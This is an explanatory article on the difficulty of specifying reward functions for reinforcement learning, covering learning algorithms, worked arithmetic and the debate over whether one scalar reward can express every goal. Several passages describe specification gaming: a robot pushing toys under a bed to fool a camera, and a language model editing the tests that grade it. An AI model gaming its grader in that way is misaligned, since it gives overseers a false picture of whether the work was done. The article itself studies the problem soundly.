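# Specifying Goals for Machines That Learn by Trial and Error: The Objective-Function Problem

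## Trial-and-error learning and the objective it serves

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the objective, or objective function, turns the result into a number, and a training procedure makes the actions that led to higher numbers more likely in future. Engineers have used it to train programs to play board games, robots to walk and, more recently, language models to write code and answer questions. Since nobody shows the system what correct behaviour looks like, the objective has to specify most of what its designers want. The objective-function problem is the difficulty of writing an objective that gives the highest score to the behaviour the designers intended.

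### The learning loop

In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made mostly of matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Sutton and Barto (2018) explain how it worked in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook. It had one matchbox for each position the game could reach. Each box held beads of several colours, one for each possible move. To choose MENACE's move, the operator drew a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes that had been used, or took some out, depending on the result. Moves that had been part of a win therefore came up more often in later games.

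The boxes and beads include all the parts of reinforcement learning. The position on the board is the situation, which textbooks call the state. Drawing a bead selects an action, the result of the game supplies the reward, and the change in the beads is the adjustment. The contents of all the boxes together make up the policy, the learned rule that determines what the system does in each situation. A policy can be probabilistic. For example, if a box holds six red beads and two blue ones, the system plays the red move three times in four on average.

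Modern systems replace the matchboxes with a neural network, but the loop is the same. At each step the system receives a description of the state and selects an action. One step later it receives a reward and a new state. The objective takes the form of a reward function, a rule that gives a number for each step or outcome. Sutton and Barto illustrate it with an office robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot's state is the charge in its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. It receives +1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so an action that increases the reward now can lead to a penalty a few steps later.

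Trial-and-error learning differs from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. A reward measures how good the chosen action turned out to be but, unlike a label, doesn't identify the correct action. A system that receives a reward of 2 can't tell from that number whether another action would have earned 10. It has to try other actions to find out, while still using the ones that already work. Much of the technical literature concerns how to balance the two.

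### Return and the discount factor

Because rewards can arrive late, training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of rewards over a whole run, with later rewards usually counted for less. The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight with each step of delay. (Sutton and Barto call it the discount rate.) If the rewards are R₁, R₂, R₃ and so on, the return is

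R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

One of the textbook's exercises gives rewards of −1, 2, 6, 3 and 2 over five steps. With γ = 0.5, the weights are 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, so the return is −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.375 + 0.125 = 2, although the unweighted rewards add up to 12. If a different policy collects a reward of 3 on the first step and nothing afterwards, its return is 3 for any discount factor. Training would favour this second policy at γ = 0.5, but not at γ = 0.9, where the first run's return rises to about 9.2.

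The rewards are the same in both comparisons, but the preferred behaviour reverses. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, even though designers often choose it for mathematical convenience. For example, discounting keeps the return finite in tasks that never end. A reward of 1 at every step of such a task adds up to infinity without discounting, but to 1/(1 − γ) with it, which is 2 when γ is 0.5 and 10 when γ is 0.9. When chance affects the outcome, the objective is the expected return, which is the average over possible outcomes.

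### Goal, objective and behaviour

Another of Sutton and Barto's exercises shows how a reward can fail to express the intended goal. A designer wants a robot to get out of a maze, so she gives it a reward of +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, with no discounting. After much training, the robot escapes no better than it did at the start. Every run that ends in an escape has a return of exactly 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand, so escaping faster would not increase the return.

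The intended goal, meaning what the designer wants whether or not it is written down, was a quick escape. The objective was the rule that awarded +1 at the exit. The behaviour was aimless wandering that eventually reached the exit, and this already earned a perfect score under the objective. A reward of −1 for every step inside the maze, which researchers commonly use, would have made the score depend on speed, as would a discount factor below 1.

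Ordinary usage blurs these distinctions. A system's "goal" may mean what its designers want, its reward function or whatever it seems to be doing. Sutton and Barto themselves define the agent's goal as maximising total reward, in line with their "reward hypothesis" that every goal can take this form. The terms should be kept separate because a system can fail in two ways. The objective may misstate the intended goal, as in the maze, or the objective may be sound but training may fail to find behaviour that scores well on it. More computing power or a better algorithm can fix a training failure but not a misstated objective, since a better search only finds high-scoring behaviour more reliably.

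Most objectives rely on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. A system can score well on the objective without achieving the intended goal, which researchers call specification gaming or reward hacking. The usual example is a program that circled for bonus points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, exam results may be a fair guide to what pupils know until a school starts teaching to the exam.

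### From animal learning to checkers

The idea that consequences shape behaviour came from the study of animals. Sutton and Barto trace trial-and-error learning to the psychologist Alexander Bain in the 1850s and to Conway Lloyd Morgan, who used the term in 1894 to describe animal behaviour he had observed. Edward Thorndike made the idea a principle, the law of effect, in 1911. If satisfaction follows an animal's response to a situation, the response becomes more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, and if discomfort follows, the connection weakens. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. The word "reinforcement" seems to have entered this literature in 1927, with the English translation of Ivan Pavlov's work on conditioned reflexes.

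In a 1948 report, Alan Turing proposed a "pleasure-pain system" that would build the law of effect into a machine. Wherever its design left an action open, the machine would choose at random and record the choice tentatively. A pain signal would cancel all the tentative entries, and a pleasure signal would make them all permanent. The scheme's weakness, which MENACE shares, is that a pleasure signal reinforces every recent choice, including those that did nothing to bring it about. Marvin Minsky named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in 1961, and Sutton and Barto regard all the methods in their book as attempts to solve it.

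Several people built machines that learned by trial and error. Thomas Ross's 1933 machine found its way through a simple maze and stored the route in its switch settings. Claude Shannon's mechanical mouse, Theseus, followed in 1952. Relays under the floor of its maze recorded the directions that had worked.

Samuel's checkers program drew wide attention. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) reported that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine play, to play better than the person who wrote its program. Samuel gave the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a list of features that probably mattered in the game. The program had to work out how much each feature counted and whether it was good or bad. Sutton and Barto credit him with the first working method to include temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects an earlier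 estimate, such as its chance of winning, by comparing it with a later one.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, saw in the checkers machines a reason for concern. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, set out to refute the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. He described how a learning program of this sort works. It gives numerical weights to such things as pieces gained or lost and mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. From time to time it stops playing, goes over the record of past games and looks for the weighting that best corresponds to games won. After 10 to 20 hours, by his reckoning, a checkers program could beat its programmer, with tactics that the programmer had not foreseen. (He also noted that the machines were clumsy in the endgame,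 because they applied one strategy throughout and the values that suited a crowded board did not suit an empty one.)

Wiener's main example was nuclear war. A machine learning when to launch missiles could not train on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to train on a war game, which needs rules for who has won. Wiener argued that if those rules do not match what a country really wants for itself, the machine may well arrive at a policy that wins the game but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. Even a careful designer would have to use some scoring rule as a proxy, because the machine cannot train on the real thing.

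He added a more everyday example, a bottle factory that is run to maximize productivity and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

A misstated purpose is most dangerous in a machine that acts faster than its supervisors can follow. Wiener also argued that the power to stop a machine is useless if people do not know when to use it, and that a fast machine may finish before anyone understands what it is doing. He compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he receives no signals about where his limbs are.

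Wiener had no case of a learning machine that had won on points in this way. His evidence was stories and thought experiments. Checkers was unlikely to provide a real example, because its rules define victory exactly.

### What to achieve, and not how

Research on trial-and-error learning declined in the 1960s and 1970s. Sutton and Barto attribute this partly to many researchers studying supervised learning in the belief that it was the same thing. They credit Harry Klopf with reviving the subject, and their own work began in 1979. By the end of the 1980s, the field had merged with the mathematics of optimal control, the theory of how to steer a system to maximise some measure over time.

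Their textbook's advice on rewards bears directly on Wiener's worry. The reward, they write, should convey "what you want it to achieve, not how you want it achieved." A chess program should earn reward for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, even if human players find these useful. If captures also earned reward, the program might learn to take pieces even when doing so loses the game. Designers can put their knowledge of good play elsewhere, such as in the policy the program starts from. Learning may be slow under this approach, since an untrained program rewarded only for winning may play many games before it has anything to learn from. The advice is also easiest to follow where rules determine who has won.

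Outside games, somebody has to decide what counts as success. Sutton and Barto suggest that the controller of a bioreactor, a vat in which bacteria make useful chemicals, might receive reward according to the rate of production. A robot arm might receive +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty for jerky movement. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) covers drones and communication networks. It also covers training on human feedback and training models to reason, two uses that have brought the method into everyday software.

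A language model first learns by predicting what comes next in a large body of text, and developers then train it further by trial and error. In this further training, the request and the text so far are the situation, the next piece of text is the action, and the model is the policy. The reward often comes once, when a grader scores the finished answer. For a programming task, the grader can be a set of tests that the code must pass. For a mathematics problem, it can be a check of the final result, and for an essay, it can be another model that marks the essay against written criteria. Where quality is a matter of taste or judgement, people compare answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts how people would judge an answer and does the scoring in their place.

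Each of these graders is a proxy. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case that nobody thought to test, and people may prefer an answer that sounds right to one that is right. Sutton and Barto treat the calculation of reward as outside the learner, because it defines the task and the learner must not be able to alter it at will. A matchbox machine plainly cannot alter its reward, but a language model with access to the computer that stores its tests may be able to edit them.

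## How a score steers the search, step by step

A fault in a grader has no effect on a trained system until the search encounters it. A language model with access to its own test files, for example, learns to edit them only if it happens to edit them during training and scores well for it. Whether and when this happens depends on how the training procedure turns scores into changes in behaviour. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Value-learning methods estimate how much reward each action leads to. Selection methods generate many candidates and keep the ones that score highest. All of these methods receive the score as a number, and none of their formulas include the designer's reason for it.

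In an invented example, a robot tidies a child's bedroom, and a camera photographs the floor afterwards. The designer wants the toys in their box. Putting them there scores 1.0. Pushing them under the bed scores 1.2, because it is quicker and the camera can't see them. At the start of training, the robot uses the box 90% of the time and the bed 10% of the time.

### Policy gradients

A policy-gradient method stores the policy as a set of adjustable numbers, or weights, and shifts them a little after each attempt. The tidying robot needs only one weight, w. The probability p that it pushes the toys under the bed is

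p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

At w = 0 the two behaviours are equally likely. At w = −2.2 the bed has a 10% probability, and p approaches 1 as w grows. The formula is the two-way case of the softmax, which gives each of several actions a probability proportional to e raised to the power of its weight.

The basic rule for changing the weights comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, who named it REINFORCE. After each attempt, every weight changes by

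Δw = α (r − b) ∂ln g/∂w

The learning rate α, or step size, is a positive number that sets how far one attempt can move the weight. The reward for the attempt is r, and the baseline b is a reference level, often a running average of past rewards, so r − b is positive when the attempt went better than usual. In the last term, g is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∂ln g/∂w is the rate at which the logarithm of that probability changes as w increases. The update therefore moves the weights to make the same action more likely after a better-than-usual reward and less likely after a worse-than-usual one.

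For the robot, the last term is 1 − p after it uses the bed and −p after it uses the box. With α = 1 and no baseline, an attempt with the bed changes w by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and an attempt with the box changes it by 1.0 × (−0.1) = −0.1. The robot uses the box nine times in ten, so the average change is 0.108 − 0.09 = 0.018. Because this is positive, w tends to rise slowly, which makes the robot more likely to use the bed. Williams proved that the average update always lies in a direction that increases the expected reward, unless no such direction exists. The method therefore follows the slope of the expected score on average without calculating it.

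The baseline leaves this average unchanged but makes the updates from single attempts much more reliable. If b is 1.02, the robot's average reward at the start, an attempt with the bed changes w by 0.162 and an attempt with the box changes it by 0.002. The average is again 0.018. Every attempt now moves w towards the higher score, whereas without a baseline nine attempts in ten moved it the other way. Williams noted that if rewards are always positive and there is no baseline, the weight follows a biased random walk and can settle permanently on the worse action. He had no general theory of when such methods succeed. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) later proved that, in tasks with a single situation, updates from individual attempts eventually reach the best action if the step size is small enough. For the robot's two scores, the step size in the proof is about 0.0002, compared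 with 1 in this example.

*Lecture 20*, a set of slides by Grosse and Ba, shows that adding the same constant to every reward can change the direction of individual updates. Suppose there is no baseline, and a program earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Right answers then become more likely, and wrong answers change nothing. If the rewards are 11 and 10, both kinds of answer become more likely when they occur, the right ones slightly more strongly. If they are −9 and −10, both become less likely when they occur. The designer's preference and the best policy are the same in all three cases.

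### From one in ten to one in a million

The average update for the robot is 0.2 × p(1 − p), where 0.2 is the difference between the two scores. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) studied this averaged rule in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*. It changes each action's weight by the product of the step size, the action's probability, and the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Because the probability is a factor in the update, an action the policy rarely takes gains weight slowly, however good it is.

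If w starts at w₀ and the step size is 1, the number of updates before the bed and the box are equally likely is approximately

T = (e^(−w₀) − e^(w₀) − 2w₀) / 0.2

The formula treats the updates as a continuous flow. The term e^(−w₀) is the starting odds against the bed. At a starting probability of 10% these odds are 9 to 1, and the sum is (9 − 0.11 + 4.39) / 0.2, or about 66. Applying the updates one at a time gives nearly the same answer, with p passing one half at the 67th. About 66 more take it to 90%. (If each behaviour has its own weight, the difference between the two weights changes twice as fast and these counts halve.)

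If the robot instead starts by pushing toys under the bed once in a million attempts, the odds against are 999,999 to 1. With the same scores and the same rule, reaching even odds takes (999,999 + 27.6) / 0.2, or about 5 million updates. Nearly all of the extra time passes with no visible change in behaviour. The first 2.5 million updates only raise the probability to two in a million, and after 4.9 million the robot still uses the bed only about once in 20,000 attempts. The probability rises from one in a thousand to one in two during roughly the last 5,000 updates.

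These figures use the average update, which includes the effect of the bed even when the robot hasn't tried it. A robot that learns from its own attempts gets no information about the bed until it uses it. If the baseline is 1.0, attempts with the box change nothing, and the robot needs a million attempts on average before it uses the bed once. That one attempt multiplies the odds of using the bed by only about 1.22. If the camera's fault were worth 100 points instead of 1.2, a single attempt would make the bed almost certain from then on, but that attempt would take just as long to happen.

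A loophole in an objective can therefore go unused for most of a training run and then take over. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, there is a 99% probability that it will not turn up in the first 10,000 attempts, and an over 99.99% probability that it will within 10 million. Finding no loophole in a short trial is therefore weak evidence that an objective is sound. The calculation assumes that the two behaviours are unrelated. But in a neural network many behaviours share the same weights, so if leaving toys beside the bed earned a good score, pushing them underneath might become more likely before the robot had ever done it.

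Small differences in the starting policy can matter even when no action is as rare as one in a million. Mei and colleagues took three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and ran the averaged update from two starting points. In both, the worst action had a probability of 94%. When the best action started at 5% and the middling one at 1%, the policy came close to the best action within about 100 updates. When those two probabilities were swapped, it took more than 7,000. From the worse start, the weight of the middling action at first grows more than four times as fast as that of the best action. The policy soon takes the middling action nearly all the time, which raises the average reward to about 0.9. The best action is then still rare and only 0.1 better than average, so its weight grows slowly.

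Mei and colleagues proved that the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates. The constant of proportionality grows as the square of 1/c, where c is the lowest probability the best action has during the run. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* finds the same sensitivity to the starting point when the updates come from individual attempts. Both papers prove that the search eventually finds the highest-scoring behaviour, even if that behaviour is a loophole.

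### Value learning

Value-learning methods don't adjust probabilities directly. They keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that follows from taking action a in state s and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. The standard introductory method is Q-learning, which stores the estimates in a table and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

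Here r is the reward for the step, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the state the system reaches. The term max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the table for any action available in that state. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new estimate of the return, which uses one more step of evidence than the old one. The bracket is the new estimate minus the old one, and α sets how much of that difference the update removes. With α = 0.3, the entry moves 30% of the way to the new estimate.

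The tidying task ends after one action, so there is no next state and the max term is zero. Suppose the table's entry for the box is already at its correct value of 1.0, and the entry for the bed starts at 0. Six attempts with the bed raise its entry to 0.36, 0.61, 0.79, 0.91, 0.998 and 1.06. After the sixth, the bed's entry is higher than the box's, so a robot that always takes the action with the highest estimate immediately switches from the box to the bed.

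Such a robot would never get that far, because the box has the higher estimate in the table throughout the first five attempts. Value learning must therefore sometimes try actions that currently look worse. The simplest rule, ε-greedy, takes a random action in a fraction ε of cases and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. With ε = 0.3 and two actions, the robot uses the bed in 15% of its attempts, so it needs about 40 attempts to use the bed six times. With a million possible actions, each would come up at random once in about 3.3 million attempts.

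As in REINFORCE, the designer's judgement affects the update only through r. If the camera gives 1.2 for a floor with no toys in view, the table's entry for the bed approaches 1.2, and the table does not record whether the toys are in the box.

### Selection among many candidates

The simplest search does no learning at all. In best-of-n sampling, a system produces n candidates, a grader scores them and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers can use this with a finished language model, by drawing several answers to a question and showing the user only the top one. If the highest-scoring behaviour has probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once, and so wins, is

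1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With the robot's starting policy, seven samples give the bed a 52% chance of winning. If the policy produced the bed only once in a million samples, an even chance would require about 693,000 samples. Only the ranking of the scores matters here, so the bed would win just as often if it scored 1.0001. The policy also stays the same, so the next request starts from the same probabilities.

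Evolutionary methods repeat the selection over many generations. They start with a population of candidate policies, score each one, and copy the better ones into the next generation with small random changes. In one simple version, the number of copies is proportional to the score. Ignoring the random changes, the ratio of policies that use the bed to policies that use the box in the tidying example then grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation. If one policy in ten uses the bed at the start, such policies become the majority after 13 generations. If only one in a million does, it takes 76 generations, and the population needs about a million members to contain such a policy at the start. In a population of a thousand, a random change would probably have to produce one first.

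The number of steps needed to bring the bed to even odds depends on the method:

| Search | Bed starts at 1 in 10 | Bed starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient (average update, step size 1) | 67 updates | about 5 million updates |
| Best of n | 7 samples | about 693,000 samples |
| Evolution (copies in proportion to score) | 13 generations | 76 generations of a population of about a million |

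The rows count different things, so they don't show which method is most efficient. In every row, though, the search comes to favour the bed, and a rare behaviour takes many attempts to find. Switching methods changes how long a fault in the objective stays hidden but doesn't remove it.

A search can favour high scores even if nothing in the system represents the score. Selection copies a policy that happens to push toys under the bed, whether or not that policy contains any information about the camera. Whether a trained system comes to want its reward is a separate question.

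### Exploration and credit assignment

Exploration means trying actions that don't look best to find out whether they are. It reduces reward in the short run, since most untried actions turn out to be worse. When the ε-greedy rule explores, it picks an action at random, so a hopeless action has the same chance as a promising one. Another approach starts every estimate too high. When the system tries an action, the reward is lower than estimated, so that action's estimate drops and the others look better by comparison. This works only early in training, before the estimates have come down.

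Policy-gradient methods explore by chance because the policy is a set of probabilities, but they stop exploring as one action becomes nearly certain. To delay this, designers often add a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Mei and colleagues proved that in their setting the bonus makes learning much faster, with the remaining error shrinking exponentially rather than in proportion to 1/t. However, the bonus also changes the policy that learning approaches. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the ideal policy for the tidying robot uses the bed about 88% of the time, not 100%, because the objective now rewards variety as well as a clear floor.

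When rewards come late, the system also has to determine which earlier action earned them, a problem Minsky named credit assignment. REINFORCE handles this crudely. In its version for long tasks, the system receives one reward at the end of each run, and the rule multiplies the sum of ∂ln g/∂w over all steps by r − b. In a game of 50 moves that ends in a win, all 50 moves become more likely, including the blunders, as with MENACE. The method can still work because blunders also occur in lost games, and over many runs their average effect is negative. But it needs a great many runs. Williams found this version especially slow, which he attributed to spreading credit evenly over all past steps. Where rewards arrive during the run, later methods improve on it by crediting each action only with the rewards that came after it.

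Q-learning passes credit backwards through its table. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that shows students every update as it happens, on a grid of 25 cells with a goal in the far corner. When the system first reaches the goal, only the entry for the final move rises. The next time it takes that path, the entry for the second-to-last move rises too, because the max term in its update now includes the raised value. The value moves back one cell per visit, so on a path of eight moves the entry for the first move reflects the goal only after the eighth successful trip. With the discount factor at 0, no value passes back, and when Jueng ran this setting, the system never learned to reach the goal.

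Credit can also pass back very slowly when a policy-gradient method has to learn a long sequence. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) analyses a chain of states in which what the system learns in one state depends on what it has already learned in others. In states further along the chain, the weight on the best action falls at first and stays below the weights of the alternatives at least until learning two places back has passed a certain threshold. The delays compound, and the total time can grow exponentially. During such a stretch, the updates make the right action less likely even though the objective is correct and the calculation has no noise.

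Rare rewards make both problems worse. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and success requires ten correct moves in a row with four options at each. A program that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million runs (4¹⁰). Until then, every reward is 0 no matter how close the program comes, the baseline is also 0, and the REINFORCE update is exactly zero.

Developers of language models face this difficulty with hard problems. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation, draws several answers to the same question and uses their average score as the baseline. If all the answers are wrong, every score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the question. With eight answers per question and a 1% chance of each being correct, this happens about 92% of the time.

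The usual remedy, called reward shaping, is to add rewards for intermediate progress. This gives the search something to follow but also adds more values that can be wrong. Williams had already run into a version of this trade-off in his simulations, where REINFORCE often needed a carefully chosen reward function to find a solution. Some of the more obvious choices had high-scoring points away from the right answer, where the search could get stuck.

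### A pit worth 5 and a pit worth 20

A misstated objective and a failed search can lead to the same behaviour. Jueng produced both on the same small grid by changing one number.

The system starts in one corner. It earns +10 for reaching the opposite corner and loses 0.1 for each ordinary step. Two cells are pits, which end the run with a reward of −10. The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps and the shortest route to a pit takes four. Jueng then raised the reward for the pits, first to +5 and later to +20, and trained the system by Q-learning for 600 runs with ε = 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95. He repeated each experiment ten times with different random numbers, and the trained system headed for a pit every time at both rewards.

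This grid is small enough to calculate the best policy exactly for comparison. The route to the goal has seven steps with a reward of −0.1 each, then a reward of 10 weighted by 0.95⁷, for a return of 6.38. The route to a pit has three such steps, then the pit's reward, R, weighted by 0.95³, for a return of 0.857R − 0.285. The two returns are equal when R is 7.774, so under the objective as written, the pit is the better choice only when R is higher than that.

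A pit worth 20 gives a return of 16.86, far more than the goal does. A system that goes there has found the true optimum of a bad objective, which is specification gaming in the strict sense. A pit worth 5 gives a return of only about 4.0. A system that goes there gives up more than a third of the return it could have had, so the fault is in the search, not the objective. The pit is closer to the start than the goal is, and falling into it ends the run, so the system rarely if ever gets far enough to learn what the goal is worth. At +5, every training run ended in a pit. Jueng reports that he at first mistook this result for specification gaming.

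The demonstration comes from a preprint that tested one algorithm on one 25-cell grid, with only ten repetitions. But the diagnosis doesn't depend on statistics, since anyone can check the threshold with the arithmetic above. The two cases need different remedies. With the +5 pit, more exploration should eventually lead the system away, because Q-learning with a table converges on the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. With the +20 pit, more exploration only confirms that the pit scores best, so the designer has to change the reward.

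Outside small grids, nobody can calculate the best policy, so engineers have to judge from the system's behaviour and how it changes with more training. Good behaviour is ambiguous in the same way. If the pit worth 20 were at the end of a long corridor and the goal were next to the start, an under-trained system would go to the goal every time, as its designers wanted, until further training led it to the pit.

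## What a single number can and cannot express

In the grid with a pit worth 20, the designer can fix the objective by lowering one number. For some goals, no such fix exists, because no choice of rewards ranks behaviour in the order the designer wants. These goals are a problem for Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis, which holds that people can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a scalar (single-number) reward.

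### The debate over one number

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the bolder claim that maximising reward in a rich environment could by itself produce perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities. Suppose a system earns +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a company that gathers pebbles. Even if pursuing one reward can produce such abilities, it doesn't follow that every goal can be expressed as a reward, and the resulting system may not be useful to anyone.

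"Reward Is Enough" argues that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of goals, different trade-offs over time, and cautious or adventurous attitudes to risk. It also argues that when nobody can write the goal down, people can supply the reward by judging the result. Its best evidence comes from games. The program AlphaZero received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss at the end of each game, and learned openings, tactics and endgames from that alone.

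Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that most real tasks have several conflicting goals. A weighted sum can combine them into one number, but some good compromises never come out on top, whatever the weights. Take an invented delivery drone with three possible plans for the day:

| Plan | Parcels delivered | Noise complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 |
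| Quiet | 4 | 1 |
| Grounded | 0 | 0 |

The operator wants as many parcels as possible with no more than one complaint a day, so the quiet plan is the best of the three. Suppose the drone earns 1 for each parcel and loses c for each complaint. The fast plan then scores 10 − 2c, the quiet plan 4 − c and the grounded plan 0. The quiet plan beats the grounded one only if c is below 4, and it beats the fast one only if c is above 6, so no value of c gives the quiet plan the highest score.

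Replacing a weighted sum with a more complex formula does not help if the formula still rewards each step separately. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that if any such reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several goals, then some weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. They also showed that, except in trivial cases, no such reward can reproduce the ranking given by any of four natural rules: putting the goals in strict order of priority, judging a policy by its worst score, counting how many targets it meets, and maximising one score while keeping another above a minimum.

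Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate scores make it easier for a machine to adapt when priorities change. If complaints start to matter more, a drone that has recorded parcels and complaints separately can recalculate which plan is best, but one that has recorded only the combined score must learn again. Their biological evidence is weaker. They argue that hunger and pain can't feed into one signal, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. However, a single reward that depended on how hungry the animal was could produce the same pattern.

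### Five conditions on preferences

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly what the hypothesis assumes, but neither confirms nor refutes it. The paper treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries that produce one history or another by chance. A history is the sequence of everything the system observes and does. A reward function that matches these preferences exists if and only if they meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, the standard account of rational choice under risk.

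Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, a person either prefers one or judges them equally good. Someone who thinks justice and mercy can't be compared does neither. Incomparability differs from indifference because a small bonus on one side would settle the choice for an indifferent person but might not for someone who finds the two options incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward function cannot encode goals that have incomparable or incommensurable parts.

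Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. A single person can usually avoid these, but a group often can't. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For any reward r, the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, as the majority preferences would require. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this identity to show that rewards learned from the pooled judgements of many people can have an error that adding detail to the model can't remove.

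Independence means that if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option must not change the preference. The drone operator's rule breaks this condition if the limit of one complaint applies to the average. The quiet plan ranks above the fast one because the fast one is over the limit. But if a coin flip each morning decides whether the drone flies or stays grounded, the quiet plan averages 2 parcels and 0.5 complaints, and the fast plan averages 5 parcels and 1 complaint. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the one with the fast plan now ranks higher.

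Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The operator ranks the quiet plan above the grounded one and the grounded one above the fast one. But a lottery between quiet and fast with any chance of fast averages more than one complaint, so it is worse than staying grounded. If the chance of fast is zero, the lottery is just the quiet plan, which is better than staying grounded. No lottery between quiet and fast is exactly as good as staying grounded, so the operator's ranking violates continuity.

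A goal that meets these four conditions can be expressed as a kind of reward. Each history has a utility, a number for how good it is, and the reward after each step can be the change in utility. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, but standard reward functions are Markov, which means they depend only on the current step.

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Under this condition, putting the same step before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by that step's discount factor. If one future is worth 3 more than the other and the factor is 0.9, it must be worth 2.7 more once the step is added before both. The added step can therefore shrink a preference between the two futures but never reverse it.

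### Two entries in the same language

Many ordinary instructions break the fifth condition. Suppose a system is told to write two journal entries, either both in English or both in French. The better language for the second entry is then whichever one the system used for the first.

Let e₁ and f₁ be the rewards for writing the first entry in English or French, and e₂ and f₂ the rewards for the second, after any discounting. The two acceptable combinations earn e₁ + e₂ and f₁ + f₂. The two mixed ones earn e₁ + f₂ and f₁ + e₂. Each pair of combinations uses all four rewards once, so

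(e₁ + e₂) + (f₁ + f₂) = (e₁ + f₂) + (f₁ + e₂)

If both acceptable combinations scored higher than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are always equal, so no reward that scores each entry separately can express the instruction.

This is a version of a proof by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They considered three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of the paths a system might take. For each, they found a task and an environment for which no Markov reward works. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

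The designer of the journal task can still get an acceptable result. A reward of 1 for each English entry gives two English entries the highest score, 2. Skalse and Abate point out that for any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation, some Markov reward makes that policy optimal. But this reward gives two French entries 0 and a mixture 1. A system that starts out writing in French would improve its score by changing one entry to English, which would make the journal unacceptable. Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly, because training in complex tasks rarely reaches the best policy.

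Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward, and the share was higher when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. The experiment can't show how often real designers will meet the problem, because the sets were drawn at random and don't represent anyone's goals. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, but it needs a complete description of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them.

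### Risk, and what could have happened

Many people would rather have a guaranteed reward of 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists usually model this caution with a curve that flattens as the total rises, such as the square root. With the square root, the guaranteed 5 has a value of 2.24 and the gamble has an average value of 1.66.

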